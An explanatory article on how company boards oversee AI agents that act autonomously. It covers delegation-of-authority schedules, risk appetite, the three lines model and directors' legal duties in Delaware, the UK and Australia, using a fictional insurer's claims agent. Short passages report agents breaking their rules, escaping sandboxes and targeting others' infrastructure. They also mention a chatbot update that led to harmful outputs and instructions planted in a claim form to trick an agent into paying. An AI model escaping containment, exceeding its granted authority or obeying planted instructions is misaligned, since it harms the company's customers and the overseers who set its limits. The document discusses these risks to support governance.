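# How boards oversee AI autonomy risk: delegated authority, reporting and directors' questions

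## What boards oversee, and what changes when AI systems act

Board oversight of AI autonomy risk is the part of corporate governance that deals with AI systems acting on a company's behalf without a person approving each step, for example by paying claims, changing code or answering customers. Directors have long set limits for managers and checked what managers did within them, and most of that practice carries over to AI. Problems arise where it depends on a person making each decision at human speed.

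### The board and management

In the UK's first corporate governance code, published in 1992, the Cadbury Committee defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled" (quoted in White & Case, 2024). Under this definition, directors govern the company, while shareholders appoint the directors and auditors and satisfy themselves that a suitable governance structure exists. The OECD describes governance more loosely, as the relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and other stakeholders, such as staff.

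Management, meaning the chief executive and the people under them, runs the company from day to day. In Britain, some managers also sit on the board as executive directors, alongside non-executive directors who have no management job. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a UK regulator, publishes the governance code for listed companies. Its non-binding *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) sets out how the board and management divide the work. The chief executive proposes a strategy, the board agrees it, and the chief executive delivers it. The board keeps a formal list of reserved matters, which are the decisions it does not delegate.

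A hypothetical insurer handles many small claims. Its board doesn't settle them, but it agrees that the company should pay them quickly, approves the budget, and sometimes asks whether customers are getting what their policies promise. Management provides the answer, because non-executive directors see little of the business themselves. The FRC therefore expects the chief executive to ensure that directors get accurate and timely information, and it expects the board to specify what information it wants and understand the assumptions behind it. The board finds its part harder when the managers who write its papers are unsure why an AI system acted as it did.

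Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. A listed company normally has one for appointments, one for audit and one for pay, and a growing number add a risk committee, which some financial firms must have. Only directors may be members. Written terms of reference state what authority the board has delegated to each committee, and the committee reports back after every meeting, but the board as a whole remains responsible for the material decisions. AI does not clearly belong to any of these committees. The audit committee already oversees financial reporting, and the FRC suggests a separate risk committee where the audit committee is short of time, perhaps with technology added to its remit. The FRC also warns against gaps between committees, and they could easily overlook an agent that is both a technology project and a way of paying customers.

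### Risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board says it will accept in pursuit of its aims. Management recommends it and the board approves it. The FRC wants the appetite clear enough to shape decisions at various levels of the company, which is a stiffer test than it sounds. "We have a low appetite for AI risk" fails it, because a claims manager cannot tell from that sentence whether to switch a new system on. A usable statement for the insurer might accept a small, stated rate of wrong payments on low-value claims and accept no case at all in which software alone refuses a claim from a customer in hardship. (How long an important service may be out of action is a different question, and boards set a separate impact tolerance for it.)

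A board can also accept too little risk. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) counts moving too slowly among the biggest dangers to a company and warns against governance so heavy that it paralyses the business. The law firm advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But a customer who waits six weeks for £200 also has a grievance, and an appetite statement that ignores the harm caused by delay gives management incomplete guidance.

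### The three lines

Directors cannot inspect everything, so they rely on some people inside the company to manage risk and on others to check. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sorts these jobs into three "lines". The first line is the people who deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. The second is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance or information security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the other two are working. The three lines operate at the same time, not in sequence.

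Internal audit differs from the risk function in being independent of management. Risk work is part of management's job, whoever the risk officer reports to. Internal audit answers to the board, which approves its plan, hires and fires its head, and meets with that person without management present. To stay independent, internal audit makes no management decisions and does not give assurance on anything it recently ran.

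In July 2026 the IIA replaced its older paper on the Three Lines Model, and the page that collects its *Statements of Position* lists the board as the new text's primary audience. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, with more on accountability and on how the lines coordinate. Accounts of the risk function's role still differ, and in some it sets policy and oversees the business. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* argues that risk staff may recommend policies but managers, and often the board, have to approve them, so the function really supports decisions. This matters for an AI system because, if the risk team picks the payment limit and the claims department merely inherits it, nobody in the business may feel answerable when the limit turns out to be wrong.

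An AI system can do first-line work, but it cannot own a risk or answer the board's questions, so a named manager has to do both. Few people in most companies understand these systems well, and an internal auditor who does will probably be asked to help design the controls. An auditor who accepts can no longer give the board an independent opinion of those controls.

### Agents, autonomy and authority

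An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as making payments or changing files, rather than only producing text. *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2025), written for Australian company directors, contrasts agents with a bank's scripted chatbot, which looks up a balance when a customer asks and does nothing else. An agent starts from a goal and works out steps towards it.

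The insurer's AI claims agent reads a claim, checks it against the policy, asks the customer for a photograph if one is missing, sets the amount and instructs the bank to pay. It can settle claims of up to £1,000, and it settles 10,000 a day at an average of £200 each, so the company pays out about £2 million a day on its instructions.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Autonomy risk is the chance of harm from actions an AI system takes without a person approving them first. Both differ from capability, which is what the system could do if allowed, and from authority, which is what it may do. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes authority, which determines the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. Two insurers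 could give their agents the same £1,000 payment limit, but one might have a clerk confirm every payment while the other has nobody check them.

Their definition of autonomy is slightly wider than the one above because it counts independence from other machines as well as from people. By that definition, a second AI system that reviews the claims agent's work makes the agent less autonomous. A board should be wary of taking comfort from this, because no person has approved the work and the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots.

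Two extreme cases show why the distinctions matter. In the first, a company connects a very capable model to nothing, and staff paste in questions and read the answers. The model might be able to plan a fraud or rewrite the payment system, but it has no means to carry out either, so its autonomy risk is close to nil. (Somebody may still follow its bad advice, but that is a different problem.) In the second, a thirty-line script with full rights over the database deletes customer records older than seven years every night. The script has almost no intelligence, but if someone changes the format of the date field, it may delete every customer record in one night.

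| System | Capability | Authority | Autonomy | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model with no tools | High | None | None | Mislead a reader |
| Nightly deletion script | Very low | Large | Full | Destroy records at once |
| Claims agent, clerk confirms each payment | High | Up to £1,000 a claim | Low | Mislead a clerk, who may catch it |
| Claims agent, paying alone | High | Up to £1,000 a claim | High | Repeat a wrong payment thousands of times |

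The script is not AI, so it falls outside the definition of autonomy risk, but it shows that harm depends on what a system is able to do. A board paper that ranked systems by how advanced their models are would put the unconnected model first and omit the script. An agent can fail in more ways than the script. An engineer can read the script's thirty lines and list the ways they might fail. An agent chooses its own steps, so it could fail in any way its passwords and tools allow, whatever limit the policy states.

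An AI system can also hold authority without making payments. Trumpler and colleagues describe systems that hold it when assessing a situation, by interpreting and ranking information before anyone acts. An agent that only sorts the insurer's claims into "routine" and "suspicious" still largely determines which claims a person will read. The same paper describes levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people design the work and the agent executes it. At higher levels, the agent forms the tasks, then breaks the goal into parts, and at the highest it interprets the goal. People own the goal at every level, but a goal such as "settle claims quickly and fairly" can be interpreted in many ways, so directors ought to know whether a person or an agent is interpreting it.

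Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise in which each stage of a supply chain orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost, and the effect depended on position. Stages nearer the producer benefited from more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse. They take this as support for treating autonomy as independent of capability. One simulated game is weak evidence for advising a real company, but it does count against assuming that a better model should be given more autonomy.

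Amanda Rischbieth, the board chair Garaca Djurdjevic interviewed, says AI offers "decision support, not decision rights". That may be a sound rule for the boardroom, but it is false of the claims agent, because the agent decides the claim and the money is paid out. Rischbieth is more convincing when she insists that directors stay accountable whatever the technology. That accountability is why the limits on what a board delegates matter.

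### Why agents strain ordinary oversight

The most obvious difficulty is that boards and their committees meet infrequently. The FRC recommends that an audit committee meet at least three times a year and that the board review its framework of risk management and controls at least once. In the four months between two audit committee meetings, the claims agent settles roughly 1.2 million claims, worth about £240 million. A human claims department would pay out as much, but its handlers would complain about an odd rule or ask a supervisor, who would often have time to act before much had gone wrong. The FRC also expects the audit committee's chair to keep in touch between meetings, and it asks for agreed triggers that escalate serious matters quickly. Oversight of agents depends mostly on these arrangements.

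Agents can also change without anyone in the company altering them. The insurer rents its model from a supplier, and when the supplier updates the model, the claims agent may interpret the same policy wording differently afterwards. Garaca Djurdjevic describes a 2025 update to Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, that temporarily instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok went on to produce antisemitic posts and instructions for breaking into a man's home. If the agent had access to a bank account, a similar change to its underlying model would affect the payments it made.

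Annual assurance can miss changes to an AI system during the year. Under Provision 29 of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2026, boards declare whether their material controls are effective. Each board decides which controls are material, and the FRC lists those over new technologies such as AI among the candidates. A control that the company tested in March may apply to a different system by June.

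An AI agent can also repeat one mistake across many customers. If 250 handlers each settled 40 claims a day, one who misunderstood the rules on water damage would get perhaps a few claims wrong, and colleagues would make different mistakes. A claims agent that misreads the rule makes the same mistake on every claim the rule covers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many decisions go wrong at once. If it affected one claim in twenty, that would be 500 customers a day, or 60,000 between committee meetings, even if no payment exceeded the £1,000 limit. A limit on each transaction, the control boards know best, would not detect the problem. If the insurer's complaints agent runs on the same model, it may well reject the complaints for the same mistaken reason.

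A company also cannot assume that an agent will follow its instructions. A&O Shearman points out that agents are probabilistic and can break their rules, that errors can spread from one system to another, and that agents can lose data or bring systems down without an attacker. It also cites recent incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes (sealed test environments) and targeted other organisations' infrastructure.

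AI agents also make some parts of oversight easier. An agent can log every step it takes, which no claims handler does, and a company that finds a fault can correct it everywhere in an afternoon instead of retraining 250 people. But somebody has to read the logs, and the knowledge needed to spot a fault is often spread across departments: claims knows the complaints, information technology holds the passwords, and procurement has the supplier's notice of the update. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit and compliance software. Sixty per cent said their organisations had not started to coordinate these functions or were only beginning to, and 9% called the effort mature. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in that finding, but poor coordination between these functions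 is also what would let a fault in a shared system go unnoticed.

### Using agents and building models

The insurer uses agents, while a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) on which other companies' agents run. The insurer's directors can narrow its agents' permissions, insist on a way to stop them and change supplier, but they have no say in how the supplier trains the model and can see little of that training. A developer's directors can delay a release or halt a training run. Their mistakes also affect more companies, because a flaw in one model reaches every customer that built on it. Developers also use agents themselves, for their own code and research.

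The line between developing and using AI is not sharp. A&O Shearman places most businesses in a "squeezed middle" between their vendors and their customers, and says almost every business will do some development itself, for instance by further training a model whose parameters anyone can download. An insurer that did this would take on part of the developer's job, including the duty to test how the training changed the model.

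### How far companies have gone

Survey figures are a poor guide to how many companies have handed real decisions to agents. A&O Shearman cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, in which 11% said their organisations were turning AI into measurable outcomes at scale. That figure does not measure deployment of agents, because the question covered AI in general and a company can run dozens of agents without being able to show a return on them. Of that 11%, over 80% reported having the governance to manage AI risk at scale, including coverage at board level. A&O Shearman concludes that good governance sets successful companies apart. That may be true, but successful companies can also better afford governance, and the respondents were assessing their own organisations.

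Trumpler and colleagues mention Pactum AI, whose agents negotiate for Walmart with many of its smaller suppliers. A&O Shearman judges that many businesses are about to rebuild their workflows around agents, and it notes that tools for building them have spread so widely inside organisations that the number of uses has grown very rapidly. A director who wants to know the company's exposure will therefore learn more from a list of the company's own agents, with the passwords each one holds, than from any international average. The list should also cover suppliers' agents. The FRC suggests that boards ask whether their supply chain uses emerging technologies, and how. For the insurer, that means asking the repair firms that send in invoices, some of which may by now have their own agents submitting bills for the claims agent to pay.

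## What the law requires of directors

Company law does not stop a board from letting software pay claims. But directors owe their company duties over how they supervise the powers they delegate, and those duties depend on where the company is incorporated. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose judges have written much of the case law on boards that failed to foresee a disaster. Directors of Delaware companies are hard to hold liable. British and Australian directors face a stricter standard, although shareholders rarely sue them.

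### The oversight duty in Delaware

Directors have a legal duty, known as the oversight duty, to see that the company has a reporting system and to act on the warnings it gives. The duty dates from a 1996 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, on a healthcare company called Caremark. The company had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, which means they sued the directors on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest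 in corporate law to win.

*Oversight Failures on Workplace Misconduct Can Support Fiduciary Duty Claims* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes two ways a board can breach its oversight duty. The board can make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or it can set one up and then fail to monitor it, so that it never learns of problems that need its attention. As the article's title indicates, the duty can now cover workplace misconduct as well as the billing offences of the original case.

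The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board, even though the programme had failed. The court held that directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. This made oversight part of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care.

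The classification matters because Delaware lets a company write into its charter that directors will not pay damages for careless decisions, even grossly careless ones, and nearly all large companies have done so. A shareholder who proves only that the board was negligent about an AI agent would therefore recover no damages from the directors. The clause cannot protect a director who acts in bad faith.

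Suing directors is also procedurally difficult, because a company's board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, including the directors themselves. To take over that decision, shareholders must use specific facts to convince the judge that at least half the board could not judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must do this before they can question anyone under oath.

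For two decades, almost no shareholders succeeded with Caremark claims, which allege that directors failed in their duty of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court then allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts that a listeria outbreak at the company in 2015 caused three deaths, a total recall and near-bankruptcy. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers did brief directors on "operational issues", and the company had at least nominally complied with food regulations.

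In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that leaving management to decide whether to brief the board on food safety could amount to bad faith, and it let the case proceed. The court said the oversight duty "would be a chimera" if such discretionary reporting were enough for a matter that was "essential and mission critical", according to excerpts on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The parties later settled for $60 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

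### Boeing and MCAS

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* in a case about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The case is the closest precedent for a board's oversight of an autonomous system. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but it moved the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot, and engineers gave it more power during development.

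The 737 MAX's engines were bigger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped one of the two readings, which left the system dependent on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

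This was authority creep, the growth of a system's powers through small changes that nobody approves as a whole. The limit also applied only to each movement. MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it, so two movements could bring the stabiliser close to the end of its travel. The claims agent's £1,000 limit likewise caps each payment but not the total.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2019 a similar fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 more.

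Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, using internal records that Delaware law had entitled them to inspect. At this stage the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, had to treat their allegations as true. On that footing, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes a board that had no regular way of learning whether its aircraft were safe:

- No committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee covered risk in general and concentrated on matters such as financial reporting.
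- The board set aside no regular time for safety, although it followed the 737 MAX's costs, production and sales.
- No rule required management to report on safety. Directors heard about it when managers chose to raise it, usually in reassuring terms.
- Employees had raised serious concerns with managers, and those concerns did not reach the board.

The directors did not ask for the information they were missing. Without understanding aerodynamics, they could have asked which systems could move the controls without the pilot, what happened if a sensor failed, and whether anything had changed since the last safety assessment. A director might not have thought of those questions unprompted, which is a reason to have a regular safety report and a committee to read it.

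The board's conduct after the first crash also counted against it. The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs.

Zurn found that the complete lack of board-level safety reporting, at a company whose business depended on safe aircraft, supported a claim that the directors had made no good-faith attempt to oversee safety. She also found the Lion Air crash so plain a warning that their inaction supported the other kind of claim, that they ignored what they knew. After the second crash, a leading director publicly described prompt and careful oversight that had not taken place. Zurn treated these statements as further evidence of the directors' state of mind, because the board's claim to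 have done these things seemed to show that it knew it should have done them.

The regulators' certification of the aircraft did not help the directors, because a company can satisfy its regulator while its board knows nothing about the risk. For the same reason, the insurer could not rely on a clean supplier audit of its claims agent. The aircraft maker's directors never faced a trial, however. They admitted no wrongdoing and settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

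### SolarWinds and the limits of the duty

In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery remarked that oversight claims had multiplied after *Marchand*, then dismissed the one before him. It concerned SolarWinds, which sells network management software. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's updates, and customers installed them. SolarWinds put the number of affected customers at up to 18,000. Its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

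The board had done little to oversee cyber risk. Management briefed one of its committees once, in February 2019, and a second briefing planned for the following January never took place. In the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board did not discuss cybersecurity, and neither committee responsible for the subject reported to it. An outsider had told the company's technology staff that it was using "solarwinds123" as a password.

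Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company of this kind, but he found no bad faith. A minimal reporting system existed, because two committees were responsible for cyber risk and one had received a briefing. The briefing described 94 incidents in the previous year as evidence that the company's response process worked, so it did not warn directors of an imminent disaster. The password was not a warning to directors either, because nobody had told them about it.

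He also distinguished breaking the law from taking a business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing had to follow food and aircraft safety regulations, and their boards had no means of checking that the companies did. The SolarWinds shareholders could point only to the US securities regulator's guidance on what companies should disclose and to a guide published by the stock exchange. Neither specified how the company should secure its systems. How much to spend on keeping criminals out was therefore a business decision, which Delaware judges avoid second-guessing. SolarWinds was also the victim of the crime, which made it harder to connect the damage to anything the board had done. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons Glasscock had given (SC Media, 2023).

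No Delaware court had held directors liable purely for failing to monitor a business risk, but Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which the directors' bad faith would justify liability.

### Must directors have a reporting system for AI agents?

Lawyers have begun to apply these cases to AI. The law firm Akin, in *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, warns that wrong or uninformed decisions about AI could in the worst case expose directors to credible claims. Akin sells advice to boards, so it has some interest in their concern. Its view depends on an argument that is worth setting out in full:

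1. Some AI agents are mission critical to the companies that run them.
2. A mission-critical risk requires regular reporting to the board, and reports that management may choose to give or withhold do not suffice.
3. Directors who have no such reporting are acting in bad faith.

If all three premises hold, a board that runs a mission-critical agent without regular reports on it has breached its duty.

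**Mission-critical agents.** The case law doesn't define which agents are mission-critical, but its examples suggest a definition. Ice cream was Blue Bell's whole business, and an aircraft maker cannot survive if passengers think its planes are unsafe. An insurer sells a promise to pay claims, so there is a good case for treating a system that decides 10,000 claims a day as mission-critical, but none for an agent that drafts job advertisements. If the insurer mostly covers ships and factories, though, small claims may be a minor part of its business, and its directors could reasonably say so.

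A stronger objection is that the activity is critical, not the technology. Zurn faulted Boeing's board for having no reporting on aircraft safety, but she did not require a report on MCAS. By that reasoning, the insurer's directors need regular reports on whether the company pays claims correctly, and they may not need a separate paper on AI. This narrows the premise, but the claims report would still have to be able to reveal the agent's mistakes. A monthly average of payment times would not show that the agent was wrongly refusing 500 customers a day.

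*Marchand* directly supports the premise that the law requires reporting to the board, and few directors would dispute it. But very little reporting can be enough. SolarWinds' directors escaped liability after one committee briefing in more than two years. A board that heard about its claims agent once, when management introduced it, and put AI in a committee's terms of reference might satisfy a Delaware court. It would still know nothing about a supplier's update to the model six months later. Directors who aim only for the legal minimum will therefore have very weak oversight, and lawyers who cite the oversight duty to justify an elaborate AI reporting regime claim more than the cases support.

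Glasscock read *Marchand* to mean that a missing control system is not enough by itself to make directors liable, and that they must have left it missing in bad faith. He thought the bad-faith requirement was especially important where no law was at stake. Directors who never thought about AI agents have been careless, and the charter clause protects directors who are careless.

A complete absence of reporting can still be evidence of bad faith, as it was at Blue Bell and Boeing, and the evidence is stronger the more the directors know. Suppose the insurer's board approved the claims agent, read that it would pay out £2 million a day, received a letter from the regulator about automated decisions, and then never asked about the agent again. A judge could more easily infer that those directors knew their duty and ignored it. If the minutes record no discussion, a court may infer that none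 took place. This gives boards an awkward incentive not to ask, because a board that learns nothing about its agents is in some ways safer from a Delaware lawsuit than one that learns a little and does nothing.

Even a repaired version of the argument has to get from business risk to lawbreaking. If the claims agent's mistake over water damage leads it to pay 500 customers a day who are not entitled to anything, the insurer loses about £100,000 a day, which is an ordinary business loss. If the same software fault instead leads it to refuse 500 valid claims a day, the insurer is probably breaking the rules on handling claims fairly, and the case moves away from SolarWinds and closer to Boeing. Directors would find it hard to know in advance which error the fault would cause. The agent can also break consumer, privacy or employment laws that existed long before it and do not mention AI.

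SolarWinds' directors could argue that their company was the victim of a crime, but that argument would be less help to directors whose company owns an AI agent. If an insurer's agent refuses a valid claim, the refusal is the insurer's own act. If a criminal tricked the agent into paying out by planting instructions in a claim form, the directors could still argue that the company was a victim. A change by the model's supplier falls between these two cases, and no Delaware ruling settles whether it would count as the company's act.

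### Lawsuits so far

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders had started to file suits involving AI, but the known ones concerned copyright.

In April 2026 a trade union's pension fund sued Shantanu Narayen, then chairman of Adobe and until recently its chief executive, along with 13 other current and former directors and officers. The fund accuses them of adopting an unlawful business strategy in which Adobe used copyrighted material to develop its AI services, according to the complaint quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Adobe Shareholder Derivative Suit 2026* (2026). The suit also alleges that they wasted company assets and breached the securities rules on shareholder votes, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability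 insurance. On 30 June a Microsoft shareholder sued that company's directors and officers, claiming that directors knowingly allowed copyright infringement, according to The D&O Diary. The suit follows earlier litigation by copyright holders.

Both suits concern what people decided to put into a model, not an agent that acted without approval, so a ruling in either would give only indirect guidance on autonomy risk. Microsoft is also incorporated in Washington State, so a judgment about its directors' duties would not bind Delaware's courts. A well-advised shareholder bringing an autonomy case would probably still follow these plaintiffs and allege that directors knowingly permitted the company to break the law. That allegation avoids the business-risk problem that defeated the SolarWinds claim.

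### The duty of care in the UK and Australia

Under British and Australian law, a director can breach the duty of care by being careless, so shareholders do not have to prove bad faith. The company cannot waive the claim in advance.

| | Delaware (oversight claims) | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bad faith | Reasonable care, skill and diligence | Reasonable care and diligence |
| Who mostly enforces it | Shareholders | Insolvency officials and regulators | The corporate regulator |
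| Can the company waive damages for carelessness? | Yes | No | No |

Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 holds a director to the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge, skill and experience expected of someone in that role. If the director knows more, the standard rises to match. A former software engineer on the insurer's board would have to use what she knows about how models fail. A colleague who knows nothing about technology would still have to meet the ordinary standard for the role.

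The most instructive British case on delegation concerns Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million. Leeson controlled both the trading and the records of it, and managers in London sent him hundreds of millions of pounds without understanding why he needed it. When the government sought to disqualify several former Barings directors, the High Court held in 1999 that directors may delegate and may trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise what they delegate and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do so. That principle probably extends to software, so directors probably could not excuse a failure to supervise an AI claims agent by saying that they relied on the technology department.

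British courts respect business judgement. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity that held 27 shares in Shell, pursue the company's directors over how they managed climate risk. The judge regarded weighing such risks as a commercial matter for the board. A shareholder who simply disagreed with the insurer's appetite for automation would probably be refused too. A complaint that directors never considered how the agent might fail would be stronger, though the shareholder would still need the court's permission to bring it.

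Australian courts test directors' conduct more often, because the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can take directors to court itself. In December 2022 it sued 11 former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino company. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the case concerned Star's dealings with junket operators, who bring high-spending gamblers to casinos, and what Star told its main bank about customers' use of Chinese payment cards. The court had to decide under section 180 of the Corporations Act whether each defendant had shown the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position.

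Two executives admitted breaches before trial. On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached their duties, but it dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, 2026). ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and it fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

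The two executives had failed to pass alarming information upwards. The Law Society Journal (2026) reports that the non-executives narrowly escaped liability and that the judge sharply criticised them for not scrutinising enough. It interprets the case as allowing boards to rely on management only until obvious warnings call for harder questions. Seah and Marazita, who advise on such cases, add that receiving too much information does not reduce a director's responsibility, and that courts may expect more care in high-risk industries.

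Under the reasoning in the Star judgment, the insurer's head of claims would face greater legal risk than the non-executive directors if she knew that the agent was refusing valid claims and kept this from the board. The directors would be much less protected once a board paper showed refusals doubling in a month, even if the figure was on page 200 and nobody pointed it out.

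## Delegated authority: what an AI agent may decide

Under the Barings judgment, directors may delegate as long as they supervise what they delegate, and a board cannot supervise an AI agent without knowing what powers it holds. Most large companies record their employees' powers in a delegation-of-authority schedule, which sets out what each employee may commit the company to, and up to what amount. An AI agent that pays customers needs an entry in that schedule too.

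### Schedules and reserved matters

A schedule begins with the board's reserved matters, which the FRC recommends listing formally so that everyone knows who is responsible for each decision. Future plc's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025) has more than 50 items. Only the British publisher's board can make political donations, approve the group's main professional advisers, or bring, defend or settle lawsuits that would cost more than £100,000, except those to recover debts. The list itself is the last reserved item, so managers cannot expand their own powers by editing it. An AI agent's limits need the same protection.

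Companies delegate other powers with smaller limits at each level down. An insurer's board might decide any claim above £5 million itself, let the head of claims settle up to £250,000 and let an ordinary handler settle up to £5,000. Whoever grants a power can take it back. The *CEO/President's Delegation of Authority* at OIST, a research university in Japan, lets the president attach conditions to a delegated power, limit it or revoke it at any time. A delegate who acts within the scope of that power binds the university.

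Having a delegation policy is easier than enforcing it. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* reports a survey of more than 200 members of the Society for Corporate Governance, an American professional body. Nearly 90% had a delegation policy, but only 40% said their organisations ran regular training on updates to it, and 49% had no formal policy on what counts as material. Respondents also found the policy hard to track and enforce. EY advises companies on these policies, so it benefits from such findings. AI agents might make enforcement easier, since a company can build a payment limit into software but has to trust employees to remember theirs. Someone would still have to keep the software limit consistent with the policy.

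Directors can also draw on an international standard, ISO/IEC 38507. *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (ISO/IEC, 2022) offers members of a governing body guidance on making their organisation's use of AI effective, efficient and acceptable. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Governance of AI by organisations*, the standard explains the technology only in enough detail for directors to understand its consequences for governance. The OECD (2026) catalogue entry, updated in July, still lists the 2022 edition, which came out before companies commonly let language models make payments. A board can use the standard to think about its own role, but how much an agent may pay depends on the business.

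### An entry for an agent

*Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a guide by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, compares agents to a workforce and remarks that no board would let people work without reporting lines and limits on their authority. The comparison is fair, but an agent needs more written down than an employee does. Governance has traditionally assumed human delegates, who can interpret an unclear instruction, ask about it or decline to act, according to Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. A head of claims' authority can be set out in a single line that lets her settle claims up to £250,000, because she already knows that it does not cover her brother's claim.

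The fictional insurer has so far written down only one limit for its claims agent, £1,000 per claim. The table shows a fuller entry that the board could ask management to adopt.

| Part of the entry | What it would contain for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The head of claims, by name |
| Purpose | Settle valid small claims promptly and correctly |
| Permitted actions | Read the claim and the policy, ask for evidence, set the amount, instruct payment; no refusals and no changes to bank details |
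| Limit per action | £1,000 per claim, counting every payment for the same loss |
| Total limit per day | £3 million |
| Approval points | A handler decides refusals, claims above £1,000 and claims from customers in hardship |
| Power to delegate | None without the owner's written consent; other agents' payments count towards the same daily total |
| Expiry and revocation | Lapses after six months, or when the model or tools change; the owner or the duty manager can withdraw it at any hour |

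The most expensive gap in the insurer's present arrangement is the lack of a limit on total daily payments. If a fault made the agent pay all 10,000 claimants the £1,000 maximum, it would pay out £10 million in a day instead of the usual £2 million, without any single payment exceeding its limit. The total could be even higher if the number of claims rose. The agent could also stay within its limit by splitting a £4,000 loss into four claims, so the fuller entry adds together all payments for the same loss.

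A daily total close to £2 million would halt payments the day after a storm, when customers most need the money, so the insurer has to name someone who can raise it within the hour. A daily total also doesn't stop moderate errors. An agent that overpaid every claim by 40% would pay out £2.8 million a day, which is below the £3 million limit. Nor does a limit on payments restrain refusals, which save the insurer money on the day, so the fuller entry leaves refusals to handlers.

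Naming an owner matters because companies often spread the job across departments. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms where the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy. When somebody challenges a decision, none of them can establish who authorised it. The head of claims can answer for the agent only if she also has the power to change its limits and stop it.

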